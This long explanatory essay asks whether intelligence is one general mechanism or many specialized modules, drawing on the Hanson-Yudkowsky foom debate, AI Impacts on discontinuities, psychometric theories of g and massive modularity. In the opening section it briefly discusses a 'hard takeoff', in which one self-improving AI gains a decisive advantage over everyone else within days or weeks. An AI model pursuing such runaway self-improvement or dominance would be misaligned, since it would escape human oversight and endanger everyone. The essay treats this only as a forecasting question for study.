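# One General Architecture or Many Specialized Tools: What the Structure of Intelligence Implies About Sudden Jumps in AI

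## Two pictures of intelligence and what each predicts about AI progress

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about both the pace and the shape of its progress. Some expect machines' abilities to jump far above their earlier trend at some point, while others expect many small improvements over a long period. Much of this disagreement comes from a question about how intelligence works, in humans as well as machines. If intelligence rests on one general mechanism, or a handful of them, a researcher who finds the missing idea might turn a weak machine into a strong one very quickly. If it is a large collection of specialized mechanisms and learned skills, no single idea is missing, and the collection has to grow piece by piece.

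The best-known statement of both pictures comes from an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued on a shared blog in late 2008 and debated in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their nickname for an AI that improves itself so fast that within weeks, or even hours, it far surpasses everything else. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, while Hanson thought it very unlikely, mainly because of what he believed minds consist of.

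### How to measure a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, provides a usable scale for suddenness. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability.) A discontinuity is a single advance that lifts a measure of progress far above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate.

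Computer chess gives a modest example. In 2007, the top rating on a long-running Swedish list of chess programs jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The size of a discontinuity depends on the earlier trend as well as the jump. If a new design adds twenty points to a test score, that is a ten-year discontinuity when scores had been rising two points a year, but an ordinary year's progress when they had been rising twenty. AI Impacts concedes that this measure requires judgement, since somebody has to decide how to extend the old trend.

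Large discontinuities seem to be rare. When AI Impacts wrote, it had verified about five advances worth more than roughly ten years of progress on measures that people cared about, and knew of several other likely cases. It excluded first appearances, such as the number of Xootr scooters in the world going from zero to one, which are uninteresting even though they count as infinitely many years of progress.

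Progress can also be very fast without any discontinuity. Suppose AI systems help to design better AI systems, which then help more. Each step comes only a little sooner than the one before, so no single advance breaks the trend, though the difference might matter little to people living through it. Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to show how a smooth process like this can go from dying out to growing. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 new ones, the reaction dies out; if each leads to 1.0006, it grows. After ten thousand rounds, the first reactor has about 0.25% of its neutrons left and the second has about 400 times as many as it started with, without a jump in either. A forecast of runaway self-improvement therefore needs different evidence from a forecast of a discontinuity, and a person can hold one without the other.

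Hanson granted that AI might make the whole world economy grow much faster, but he did not believe that one project would shoot ahead of all the others. In 2008 he called this question of "locality" the real sticking point. He instead envisioned a large community of AI developers with shared standards and real customers, whose systems improve mostly by accumulating more and better knowledge. The sector as a whole might then grow very quickly without any firm getting far ahead.

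### Architecture, content, modules and insights

The architecture of a mind or a program is the set of mechanisms by which it learns and processes information, and its content is the knowledge and skill it holds. In a library, the rules for buying, cataloguing and shelving are architecture and the books are content. A better catalogue helps more readers than a new book does, because it makes every book easier to find. Content can be learned or entered by hand, as in Cyc, a project to put common sense into a computer.

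A module is a mechanism specialized for one kind of subtask. For example, the spell-checker in a word processor only checks spelling, but it can do so in a love letter or a tax appeal.

An insight is a new idea about design or training that improves a system, as distinct from more computing power or data. By analogy, a delivery firm has an insight when it finds a better order for visiting the same addresses, whereas buying ten more vans only adds resources. Yudkowsky used the word only for knowledge that drastically reduces the work needed to solve a wide range of problems. His example was calculus, which made a whole class of physics problems easier.

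Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Savings that come from a single inheritance, for example, are lumpier than the same sum built up through monthly deposits. Hanson thinks most innovation resembles the monthly deposits. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he pointed to records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, where the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement, and to academic citations, where the most-cited papers collect a fairly small share of the total in every field. Big ideas also tend to need many small matching ones before they work, which makes progress smoother still. Hanson took this general pattern as his default for intelligence, without evidence specific to intelligence, and would keep it until someone showed him that intelligence is an exception.

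People talk past each other a fair amount because they use "architecture" and "content" in different senses. Hanson defined a system's content as its "small modular features" and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. An inborn mechanism for recognizing faces is architecture under the usual division between design and learning, because nobody learned it, but it is content under Hanson's definition, because it is small and separable. Hanson partly acknowledged the problem in the 2011 debate, when he said he would call most of what fills a head content where Yudkowsky might call it architecture. So when one man says that architecture matters most and the other says content does, they may be disagreeing about whether inborn design matters more than learning, or about whether a few large pieces matter more than many small ones.

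The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* distinguishes evolved modules from learned modules by how much of their specialized information comes from the genes and how much from general-purpose learning during life. An adult brain could be full of specialized parts on either account, but the difference matters a lot to someone building a machine. Programmers would have to find a counterpart for each evolved module, whereas training might produce the learned ones without anyone designing them.

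### Yudkowsky: a small change in design, an enormous change in ability

Summarizing his position in December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that "intelligence is mostly about architecture" and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. He saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things, and knowing many things as a result of that ability.

His main evidence was the chimpanzee. The human and chimpanzee lines split about five million years ago, the two species share some 95 per cent of their DNA, and their brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in humans. He argued that five million years is too short for evolution to build much complicated new machinery, yet only humans do science. Removing a little of the human design therefore seems to remove nearly all of the ability that matters. He compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90 per cent of the digits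 right still fails to reach the person. If minds are like that, an AI project might work for years on a machine of little use and then reach human-like intelligence with one or two more changes.

In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights were needed, each the size of Judea Pearl's mathematical account of cause and effect. He was sure the number was neither one nor a thousand, and he doubted it was a hundred. He called this an intuition, which he formed by looking over an encyclopedia of cognitive science and asking how much of it people already understood. Later in the debate, when Hanson pressed him on how many architectural breakthroughs a single project would need to overtake the world, he said it seemed more like one or two. Both estimates are guesses by someone who had thought hard about the matter, and should be weighed as such.

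The chimpanzee argument is stronger than the guesses, but it rests on one case, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Hanson also offered a rival explanation, that humans gained the ability to pass on what they learned. Culture helps a species little until its members can copy, remember and communicate well enough to keep it, and then it helps a great deal. Modest improvements in several abilities could therefore have carried humans over the threshold without an important change in the brain's design. Hanson added that chimpanzees fail in human society partly because, like most wild animals, they will not take orders. Yudkowsky asked whether a domesticated chimpanzee would make a good scientist. Hanson replied that many laboratory roles take little intelligence, which did not answer the question.

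Both men accept that a small biological change had vast effects. They disagree about whether those effects came from better individual thinking or from a new way for people to pool their results.

### Hanson: many modules, so no single improvement adds much

In April 2016, Hanson discussed this question with Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then investigating risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's published notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), include his summary of the argument he opposes. According to this argument, the brain produces human-level intelligence using a fairly small number of algorithms or large-scale design features. A single new insight into the structure of intelligence could therefore improve AI a great deal and help researchers find the next insight sooner, so a few such insights could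 feasibly bring AI to or past the human level in many fields. Some people extend this argument to a "hard takeoff", in which one AI gains a decisive advantage over everyone else within days or weeks.

Hanson disputes the starting point. To him, the brain seems to consist of many modules with different structures, and a single mental task may use many of them. The more modules a system has, the less an improvement to any one of them is likely to improve the whole system's performance. He therefore concluded that a few more innovations would not be enough for human-level AI. How much an improvement helps also depends on how the modules combine, since fixing one that holds back all the others helps far more than fixing one that works alone.

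Hanson argues mostly by comparison. Organisms, ecosystems, economies and large programs usually improve through many small changes to details rather than through a new central plan. Google's advances in software gave it a large lead in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. In the debate with Yudkowsky, his favourite comparison was a city. New York is immensely valuable, and nobody understands at any depth why it works. A planner could list its faults and build a city with a better layout in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from its inhabitants and the many particular things they do. Hanson does not expect a deep theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest, or a deep theory of minds to do the same for one mind.

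Yudkowsky thought the comparison assumed what it was meant to prove. According to a summary in the same book, he saw intelligence as more like a car than a city, a single machine with inputs and outputs that a team can specialize in building. His objection is fair. Economies and ecosystems have many parts and improve gradually, but that doesn't settle whether minds are like them. Still, if nearly everything else of comparable complexity improves gradually, anyone who expects intelligence to be different should explain why.

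Hanson restated his case in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016). In a single paragraph, he gives fifteen replies to advocates of a sudden local takeoff. One is that sixty years of AI research have shown that high-level architecture matters only modestly. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed, though he counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the idea. Hanson also wrote before large language models, so his remark about sixty years of research doesn't cover them.

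Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI project would have to improve. Hanson supposed a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness. Together they multiply it about a million times, which he called nowhere near enough for one project to go from insignificance to dominating the world. He thought that would take more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Yudkowsky estimated two to six orders of magnitude between the point where an AI can sustain its own improvement and the point where it commands advanced nanotechnology. Twenty doublings come to about six orders of magnitude, enough for Yudkowsky's estimate but far short of Hanson's, so the two would have disagreed even if they had accepted the same number of insights.

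In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson reasoned that if intelligence has ten pieces, each must be big, and if it has a hundred thousand, it is not simple. He said his view could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

### Nobody needs a chemistry module

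A common objection to the many-modules picture is that evolution cannot have given humans separate modules for chemistry, mechanical engineering and programming, because our ancestors did none of these things. The abilities arose together as by-products of others that did help people survive, so they seem to come from one general capacity. If so, AI researchers should expect to build a machine chemist and a machine engineer at about the same time.

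The objection is sound against a theory that gives each activity its own module, but hardly anyone holds that theory. A modular mind would instead have parts for subtasks that many activities share, such as holding a shape in mind, judging a quantity or keeping track of who said what. A carpenter similarly makes both wardrobes and chests of drawers with a saw, a drill, a screwdriver and a tape measure, each good for a narrow operation. The mind would be general because its parts, together, cover the subtasks of many activities. Hanson also described the brain this way to Open Philanthropy, with many modules at work on one task.

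Both pictures can therefore explain human success at chemistry, so it favours neither. The toolbox analogy shows that a modular mind could be general, but leaves open whether the human mind is modular. It also makes the gradual picture somewhat less reassuring, because adding one missing module could let an AI do many new tasks at once, just as a household with every other tool could put up shelves, hang a door and assemble a bed once it bought a drill.

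### A few ways of learning, a complicated result

Open Philanthropy's view in 2016 fell between the two. Its staff saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as significant as deep learning (the training of many-layered artificial neural networks), would be enough for an AI that matches or exceeds humans in crucial ways. They thought a few insights were more likely to let an AI learn very quickly how to get better at many things than to make it better at them directly. The finished system might be quite complicated, but its complexity would come from a small set of learning algorithms or architectures.

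This somewhat weakens Hanson's strongest observation, that a working mind contains a mass of specialized parts. If learning can produce such parts, we can't infer much from their number about how many ideas a designer needs. The designer's task depends on how much of the specialization must be there before learning starts.

Hanson's answer comes from Doug Lenat, the creator of Cyc. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb, and he concluded from it that the main obstacle was a shortage of content, because the more knowledge a system has, the faster it can learn. On that view, a system with a brilliant learning method but almost no knowledge will learn slowly for a long time, so its inventors will have no sudden lead. Hanson and Open Philanthropy therefore disagree mainly about how fast a system can learn when it starts with little knowledge. Yudkowsky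 expected such learning to be fast, because a machine able to understand the internet could absorb what people had already written there.

### Three links from the mind to a jump

The argument for a sudden jump makes three linked claims: the human mind has a simple core, so a machine needs only a few insights to match it, so ability will rise suddenly when somebody has those insights. The argument for gradual progress is that the mind has many modules, so matching it takes many insights and ability will rise slowly. The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence*, which catalogues the arguments in this dispute, treats the simplicity of intelligence and the lumpiness of progress as different framings of one cluster of disagreements. The three claims should be kept separate, because any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

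Even if evolution assembled the human mind out of hundreds of makeshift devices, engineers may still find a cleaner design that does the same work and arrives all at once. Yudkowsky observed that aircraft have to produce lift but do not flap their wings. He is the leading advocate of the view that AI depends on a few deep insights, yet he called the brain a haphazard product of evolution, so his case never relied on human minds being tidy. Evidence that the brain is a patchwork would weaken one reason for expecting a simple machine design, but not the others.

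Even if the mind has a simple core that nobody ever discovers, a jump could still come from whole-brain emulation, a proposed technique in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of its cells on a computer. This would take a long series of improvements in scanning, cell modelling and hardware, but no discovery about the architecture of thought. Hanson, the leading sceptic about sudden takeoffs, described in 2011 how such a jump could be sudden. An emulation that is almost right is useless, he said, but one that works is as capable as the person it copies and has all of that person's knowledge. If computing were cheap by then, its owners could run a great many copies at once. He thought computing would more likely still be expensive, which would soften the shock.

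The last claim can also fail on its own. The core may be simple and a few insights may suffice, but researchers may already have them. They would then only need to gather enough computing power. AI Impacts notes that people would traditionally expect this to bring continuous progress, although some argue for a jump even there. *Secret sauce for intelligence* makes the same point about hardware as a bottleneck. The insights may also come far apart. If there are ten, as Yudkowsky guesses, and they contribute equally, account for all the progress, and arrive at regular intervals over fifty years, each adds five years of average progress. That is about the size of the chess step of 2007 and half the size at which AI Impacts begins to call discontinuities rare. For a large jump, several insights would have to arrive close together, or one would have to contribute much more than the rest.

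A simple core of intelligence would not guarantee a sudden jump either. AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. To expect one from a simple core of intelligence, a forecaster would need reason to think both that intelligence is simpler than those inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that historians of technology have so far missed.

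## What the general factor of human intelligence is and what it shows

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, is likely to be better than average at imagining how a solid shape would look from another side. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in hundreds of studies. It is the most obvious evidence that the human mind has a simple core. The strength of that evidence depends on what causes the pattern, which psychologists have disagreed about for more than a century.

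### Spearman's schoolchildren

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported tests on the twenty-four oldest children of a village school. He measured how finely each child could tell apart two weights, two tones or two shades. To estimate their intelligence, he used a ranking for cleverness in school and asked the two oldest children, separately, to rank the others for "sharpness and common sense out of school". He then correlated each of the three senses with each of the three rankings. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38, where 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.

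At a preparatory school for Harrow, Spearman compared boys' results in classics, French, English and mathematics with their pitch discrimination and musical ability. Every pair of measures correlated positively, with coefficients from 0.40 to 0.83. Musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40), which would be surprising if musical ability depended mainly on a good ear.

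Spearman concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open whether there was one function or several, and he declined to discuss what it might be. His evidence was thin. The main figures for pitch came from only twenty-two boys, and when he corrected for measurement error, two of his estimated correlations came out at 1.01 and 1.04, although no true correlation can exceed 1. He also found an exception, because two Latin exercises shared something that two French exercises did not. Still, the basic pattern of correlations between dissimilar abilities has held up ever since.

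### How to extract a factor

Factor analysis, which developed alongside Spearman's idea, is a technique for finding a few hypothetical variables that would account for a table of correlations. In the simplest case there is one such variable, and each test has a loading, which is its correlation with that variable. If two tests have nothing else in common, they should correlate at the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.4. The analyst finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. The variable with those loadings is the general factor, or g.

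The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the spread in people's scores) that g accounts for, so a loading of 0.8 means 64 per cent. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, say that g usually accounts for about 40 or 50 per cent of the total variance across a varied set of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which looks for a similar factor in the test scores of AI models, gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent for humans. The figure is higher when researchers use the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person, instead of a factor, because the component also picks up some of the variance peculiar to each test.

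g therefore leaves about half of the variance unexplained. This remainder is also structured, because the tests form clusters. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. In a 1993 survey of more than 460 data sets, the psychologist John Carroll arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge, and crystallized knowledge, which means using what one has learned. Fluid reasoning is very hard to separate from g, and the two correlate at 0.93 or higher in the studies that Kovacs and Conway cite.

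Once we know that the tests all correlate positively, we learn nothing more by finding g, because a table of positive correlations always yields, as a matter of algebra, a general factor with positive loadings. Saying that tests correlate because of g therefore only redescribes the correlations, unless we can also say what g is.

### The case for a real general ability

Different sets of tests produce almost the same g factor, which suggests that g is not an accident of the tests psychologists happen to use. Krakauer cites a 2004 comparison in which the g factors of independently constructed test batteries correlated above 0.95. Kovacs and Conway (2019) do not believe in a general ability, but they accept this result for batteries that cover enough different abilities.

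*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews evidence that g predicts school achievement, job performance, the chance of entering a profession, and even health and survival. The factor predicts these outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own. It is also heritable and correlates with brain size and cortical thickness.

All this shows that g measures something stable and important, but a mixture of many things can be stable and important too. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from people's income, education and social position. Socioeconomic status is useful for prediction, but it doesn't cause anyone's income or education. In their view, g likewise summarizes a person's performance on many tests but doesn't cause it.

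A defender of general ability could answer by finding a single cause of g. Arthur Jensen, a leading theorist of g, proposed the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck stressed how efficiently nerves transmit signals. The condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, looks promising, but according to Kovacs and Conway it explains only 10 per cent of the variance in g. The long search has not produced agreement, which counts somewhat against a single cause, though brains are hard to measure and the right quantity may be one nobody has tried.

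### Thomson: many small processes

In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called "bonds", and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are a thousand processes, and a person's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in another. Each of six tests draws on its own random sample of 400 processes, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those processes. Any two tests will share about 160 processes, because 40 per cent of the first test's 400 will also be in the second test's sample. If all processes vary equally between people, the correlation between the two tests is the shared fraction, 160/400, or 0.4. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux,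 2025) gives the general rule that if two tests draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of the processes, their expected correlation is the square root of p₁ × p₂.

All fifteen pairs of tests therefore correlate at 0.4. If each test is scaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 6. Because the correlations are all equal, the variance of the first principal component is 1 plus the sum of any one test's correlations with the other five, or 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, which is half of the total. A researcher who saw only this result might well report a strong general factor, even though the mind in the example has a thousand independent parts.

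Suppose instead that there is a single general ability, that each test has a loading of 0.63 on it, and that the rest of each score is specific to that test. Every pair of tests again correlates at 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.4, and the first component again accounts for half of the variance. The general ability contributes 40 per cent of the variance, and the other 10 points come from the test-specific parts of the scores. The correlation table is identical to the previous one, so it can't show which kind of mind produced it.

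Thomson's and Spearman's theories also predict the same correlations when tests differ in how many processes they draw on. If one test draws on 64 per cent of the processes and another on 25 per cent, they correlate at 0.4, just like two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on a single cause. The close agreement between batteries does not distinguish the theories either, because six more tests of the same random kind would correlate at 0.4 with the first six and with each other, as they would if one cause lay behind all twelve. *Measuring mental capacity* develops a modern version of Thomson's theory and concludes that it and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

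Tredoux objects that a bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided Spearman's factor into parts. He adds that Thomson never explains how the mind would choose the right bonds for a problem or combine their partial solutions. That second complaint is fair, and Thomson was also vague about what a bond is. But the division matters a great deal to someone who wants to build a mind, because finding one mechanism is a different task from finding a thousand, even if each of the thousand is useful for many purposes.

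### Skills that help one another grow

In mutualism, abilities become correlated as a child develops because they strengthen one another, whereas in Thomson's theory test scores are correlated because the tests overlap. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) introduced mutualism with a comparison to lakes. A biologist who measured water quality and the diversity of plants and animals in many lakes might find that good lakes were better in every respect. She would not need a general lake factor to explain this, because the parts of a lake support one another. In the same way, better short-term memory helps a child develop better problem-solving strategies, which in turn make more efficient use of memory.

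The equations in their model come from ecology. On its own, each mental process would grow quickly at first and then level off at a limit, which depends on biological resources such as the size and speed of the brain systems behind it. Every other process adds a little to its growth. When growth stops, the level of a process equals its own limit plus a small fraction of the sum of the others' levels. The simulations had sixteen processes with an average limit of 3, and the fraction was 0.05. An average process therefore ended at 12 instead of 3, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12.

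Van der Maas and colleagues simulated a thousand people under three sets of assumptions. When the limits were independent and the processes did not help one another, the scores were uncorrelated. When the limits were correlated, as they would be if they all depended on a single resource, the scores correlated at about 0.5. When the limits were independent but the processes helped one another, the scores again correlated at about 0.5. A single factor fitted the second and third sets equally well. When processes helped others in their own group more than those in other groups, the simulation also produced a hierarchy like Carroll's.

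People with the same high g in this model can have it for different reasons. One might have started with an exceptional capacity for memory and another for language, while a third had no serious weakness. The model also shows that improving one part of a mind can improve the others. With the values above, raising the limit of one process by 1 raises its own final level by about 1.14 and that of each of the other fifteen by about 0.19, or nearly 3 in total for those fifteen. These numbers are only illustrative, since van der Maas and colleagues chose the strength of the help arbitrarily. But Hanson's argument that improving one module among many should do little for the whole holds only if the modules do not help one another much.

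Mutualism has some support from child development. In a 1949 study, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and performance at eighteen. The correlation rose during childhood and was high from about age eleven. The mutualism model produces a similar rise because it assumes that the speed of a child's early growth has no effect on the final level. To explain the same pattern, a theory of fixed general ability needs an extra assumption, such as that infant tests measure the wrong things.

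### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway start from research on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. In a word-span test, people hear a list of words and repeat it. In a reading-span test, they read sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. Both tests require people to store and retrieve words, but the reading-span test predicts reasoning ability better. It places an added demand on executive processes, which keep attention on the goal and shut out distractions. Neuroscientists associate these processes with the brain's multiple-demand network.

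Process overlap theory holds that many different tests require executive processes, while verbal or spatial processes matter only for tests with verbal or spatial content. The shared executive processes make all the tests correlate, and the specific ones produce the clusters. The theory resembles Thomson's, but Kovacs and Conway specify which processes overlap and drop his assumption that strengths simply add up. If somebody loses track of the task on half the questions, even a perfect vocabulary will not raise the score much above half. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck, and good ones make success possible but don't guarantee it.

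A bottleneck would explain two findings that don't follow from either Spearman's single factor or Thomson's sum of bonds. First, correlations between tests are stronger among people of low ability than among people of high ability. This would be expected if weak attention lowers every score in the first group but rarely affects scores in the second. Second, a person's worst performance on a task is more closely related to g than their best. In one experiment on reaction times, g correlated almost twice as strongly with the slowest responses as with the fastest, though a later study found no such effect among people in the top 1 per cent of ability.

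Kovacs and Conway deny that their theory brings back general ability under another name. Tests of different executive processes correlate only weakly with one another, which suggests several distinct processes rather than a single controlling one, and no one process has to take part in every test. This defence is reasonable, but their theory is still closer than Thomson's to the idea of a general core, because it gives a fairly small group of processes a part in a great many tasks. They also concede that psychologists still define these processes only in broad terms, so nobody can yet say how small the group is.

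### What could tell the explanations apart

Brain damage provides evidence beyond the correlations. An injury can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, and an injury elsewhere can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if people used the same single ability for both. Van der Maas and colleagues report that Jensen and Eysenck used similar cases against Thomson, arguing that losing a random batch of widely shared bonds should lower nearly every score. Both arguments seem right to me when applied to the simplest version of the theory each one opposes.

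The injuries fit most easily with a mind in which some processes serve many tasks and others serve only a few. A defender of g can reply, without contradiction, that the injuries affect only the specific abilities lower in Carroll's hierarchy, but then the general ability explains less and less.

An experiment that strengthened one process and left everything else alone would be more decisive. If Thomson is right, only the tests that use that process should improve, and they should do so at once. If mutualism is right, other abilities should also improve, but gradually and mainly in minds that are still developing. If there is a single general ability, only a change to that ability should improve all abilities together. Working memory training comes closest to such an experiment, and the results are mixed. Burkart and colleagues report that the gains sometimes carry over to general intelligence,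 but that some procedures fail and it is often unclear whether people have better memory or have just learned better strategies.

Test scores may also contain more information than their correlations do. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a short research note, points out that a model with a few factors confines people's expected scores to a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors. Thomson's model with many abilities seems to impose no such limit. The note suggests using this difference as a test, though random noise in real scores would make the surface hard to detect.

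### Differences between people and the machinery they share

Even if psychologists found a single cause of g, it might not be the mechanism that makes people intelligent. Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't detect anything that everyone has to the same degree. If all the vans in a delivery fleet have identical engines, differences in their speed must come from something else, such as the tyres, even though no van could move without its engine. Similarly, humans could share a powerful general learning mechanism that varies too little between people to explain differences in their test scores, while g reflects something more ordinary, such as how well they concentrate.

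The general factor, g, is a feature of a population and does not measure how general any one member of it is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* draws this distinction, and Kovacs and Conway illustrate it with the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have abilities and limitations but no g. Jensen agreed that researchers could discover a mental process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing several.

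In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes giving people seventy problems about if-then rules. Many more people solved the problems about social exchange or physical danger than the ones about arbitrary rules, as we would expect if everyone has specialized mechanisms for those ancient concerns. Yet people with a higher g were more accurate on all three kinds. Specialized mechanisms are therefore compatible with both g and a positive manifold.

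This limits what either side of the AI debate can conclude from g. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee argument is about what nearly all humans have and chimpanzees lack, and g cannot be used to identify that because it ranks humans against one another.

### General intelligence in animals

Burkart and colleagues conclude that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, although animal minds have often served as the standard example of a bundle of specialized instincts. A digging wasp that measures a hole for its larva, for instance, must restart the whole sequence if something interrupts it. Burkart and colleagues argue that a factor in animals' scores should count as general intelligence only if it is also associated with reasoning and flexible behaviour. Studies of rodents increasingly meet such criteria, but researchers have hardly applied them to primates or birds.

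The journal published 28 commentaries on the article. Some discussed how g, which concerns differences within a species, relates to G, which concerns differences between species. G can exist without g, because every member of one species might outperform every member of another on every task even if an individual's success on one task did not predict its success on another. The chimpanzee argument needs something like G, so finding g in mice would give it little support. Another objection was that positive correlations alone are not evidence of a general ability, the same difficulty Thomson raised for humans.

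The correlations in animals are also rather weak. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They judged the support for general intelligence relatively weak and warned that factor analysis and similar methods can produce spurious results when applied incorrectly.

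The share of variance explained by a general factor means little unless the number of tests is known, because a small battery can make weak correlations look like a strong general factor. If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.185, the first principal component explains (1 + 3 × 0.185)/4, or about 39 per cent of the variance, which is similar to the human figure. But four completely unrelated tests would already give 25 per cent, and with twenty tests at the same 0.185 correlation, the share falls to about 23 per cent.

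Correlations between animals' scores on different tasks may not come from intelligence. A hungry or bold animal may try harder at every task, and many of the tasks require the same simple associative learning. However, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, note that mice and some birds do show a first component with properties like those of g. They think animals are worth studying because researchers can do causal experiments on them that would not be feasible on humans.

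Burkart and colleagues think general intelligence is compatible with modules in both animals and people. They describe the mind as a mixture of evolved (primary) and learned (secondary) modules, and they expect the mixture to differ a lot between species. An individual uses its general abilities to build secondary modules, which come to run automatically with practice.

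## The case for a mind made of many specialized mechanisms

Burkart and colleagues attribute much of the mind to modules. Some psychologists and philosophers go further and hold that the mind, including the part that reasons and decides, consists wholly or mostly of modules. This thesis, called massive modularity, is the strongest version of the view behind Hanson's forecast. Its defenders and critics often mean different things by "module", so it helps to know where the word came from.

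### From Fodor's modules to massive modularity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor started the modern debate with his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. His modules resemble reflexes. They are fast and automatic, respond to one kind of input and give simple outputs, and people cannot observe how they work by introspection. He also expected each to have a fixed place in the brain, develop on its own schedule and break down in its own way. He considered these features typical of modules but not necessary, and thought a system could be more or less modular.

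The feature Fodor cared about most was encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use everything the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Your visual system does not use your knowledge of their length. Fodor thought this was useful, because an animal that saw what it expected or wanted to see would not survive long. He believed perception and language work this way but reasoning does not.

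In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban define modules more loosely, by functional specialization. They count as a module any mechanism that evolved to do a particular job by handling certain kinds of information in its own way. Whether it is also fast, automatic or encapsulated depends on the job. They compare modules to body parts such as the skin, the liver and the aorta, which are all specialized but share no useful list of features. A module can also do work it did not evolve for, because it responds to the form of its inputs, so a mechanism for recognizing faces might respond to a cartoon.

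The looser definition makes it easier to believe that reasoning is modular too. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby helped found evolutionary psychology, which explains mental mechanisms by the problems our ancestors faced. They compared the mind to a confederation of hundreds or thousands of dedicated computers. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, Sperber called the mind modular "through and through", with some modules as small as a single concept. He recalled that even Tooby warned him against going too far. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a hierarchy in which modules are made of smaller modules, down to a bottom layer.

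### Specialists and jacks of all trades

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When two problems need different solutions, one general solution is usually worse than two specialized ones.
2. Our ancestors had to solve a great many different problems, such as finding food, choosing mates, avoiding predators and exchanging favours.
3. Natural selection tends to favour better solutions.
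4. The human mind therefore probably contains many specialized mechanisms.

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, objects that the solution to a problem can be a body of knowledge instead of a mechanism. In his library model, a general reasoner consults specialized stores of inborn information about subjects such as objects, plants and other people, as one reader can use a cookbook in the kitchen and a road atlas in the car. Cosmides and Tooby's criticism of the jack of all trades, that he does badly because he treats every problem alike, doesn't apply to a reasoner with a good library. Samuels offers the model as an account of reasoning, and accepts that there may be modules for vision and language.

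His model places specialization in the mind's content rather than its architecture. If he is right, a mind can hold a great deal of specialized material and still have one reasoning mechanism, and an AI developer would need to build one good reasoning mechanism and find some way to supply it with that material.

Villena (2023) makes two further objections in *Massive Modularity*. The argument compares a mind made of modules with a single all-purpose device, as if these were the only options. It also assumes that we can tell where one ancestral problem ends and the next begins. Choosing a mate might count as one problem, or it might divide into judging health, age and loyalty, each of which could be divided further. If there is no natural way to count these problems, we can't use them to work out how many modules the mind has.

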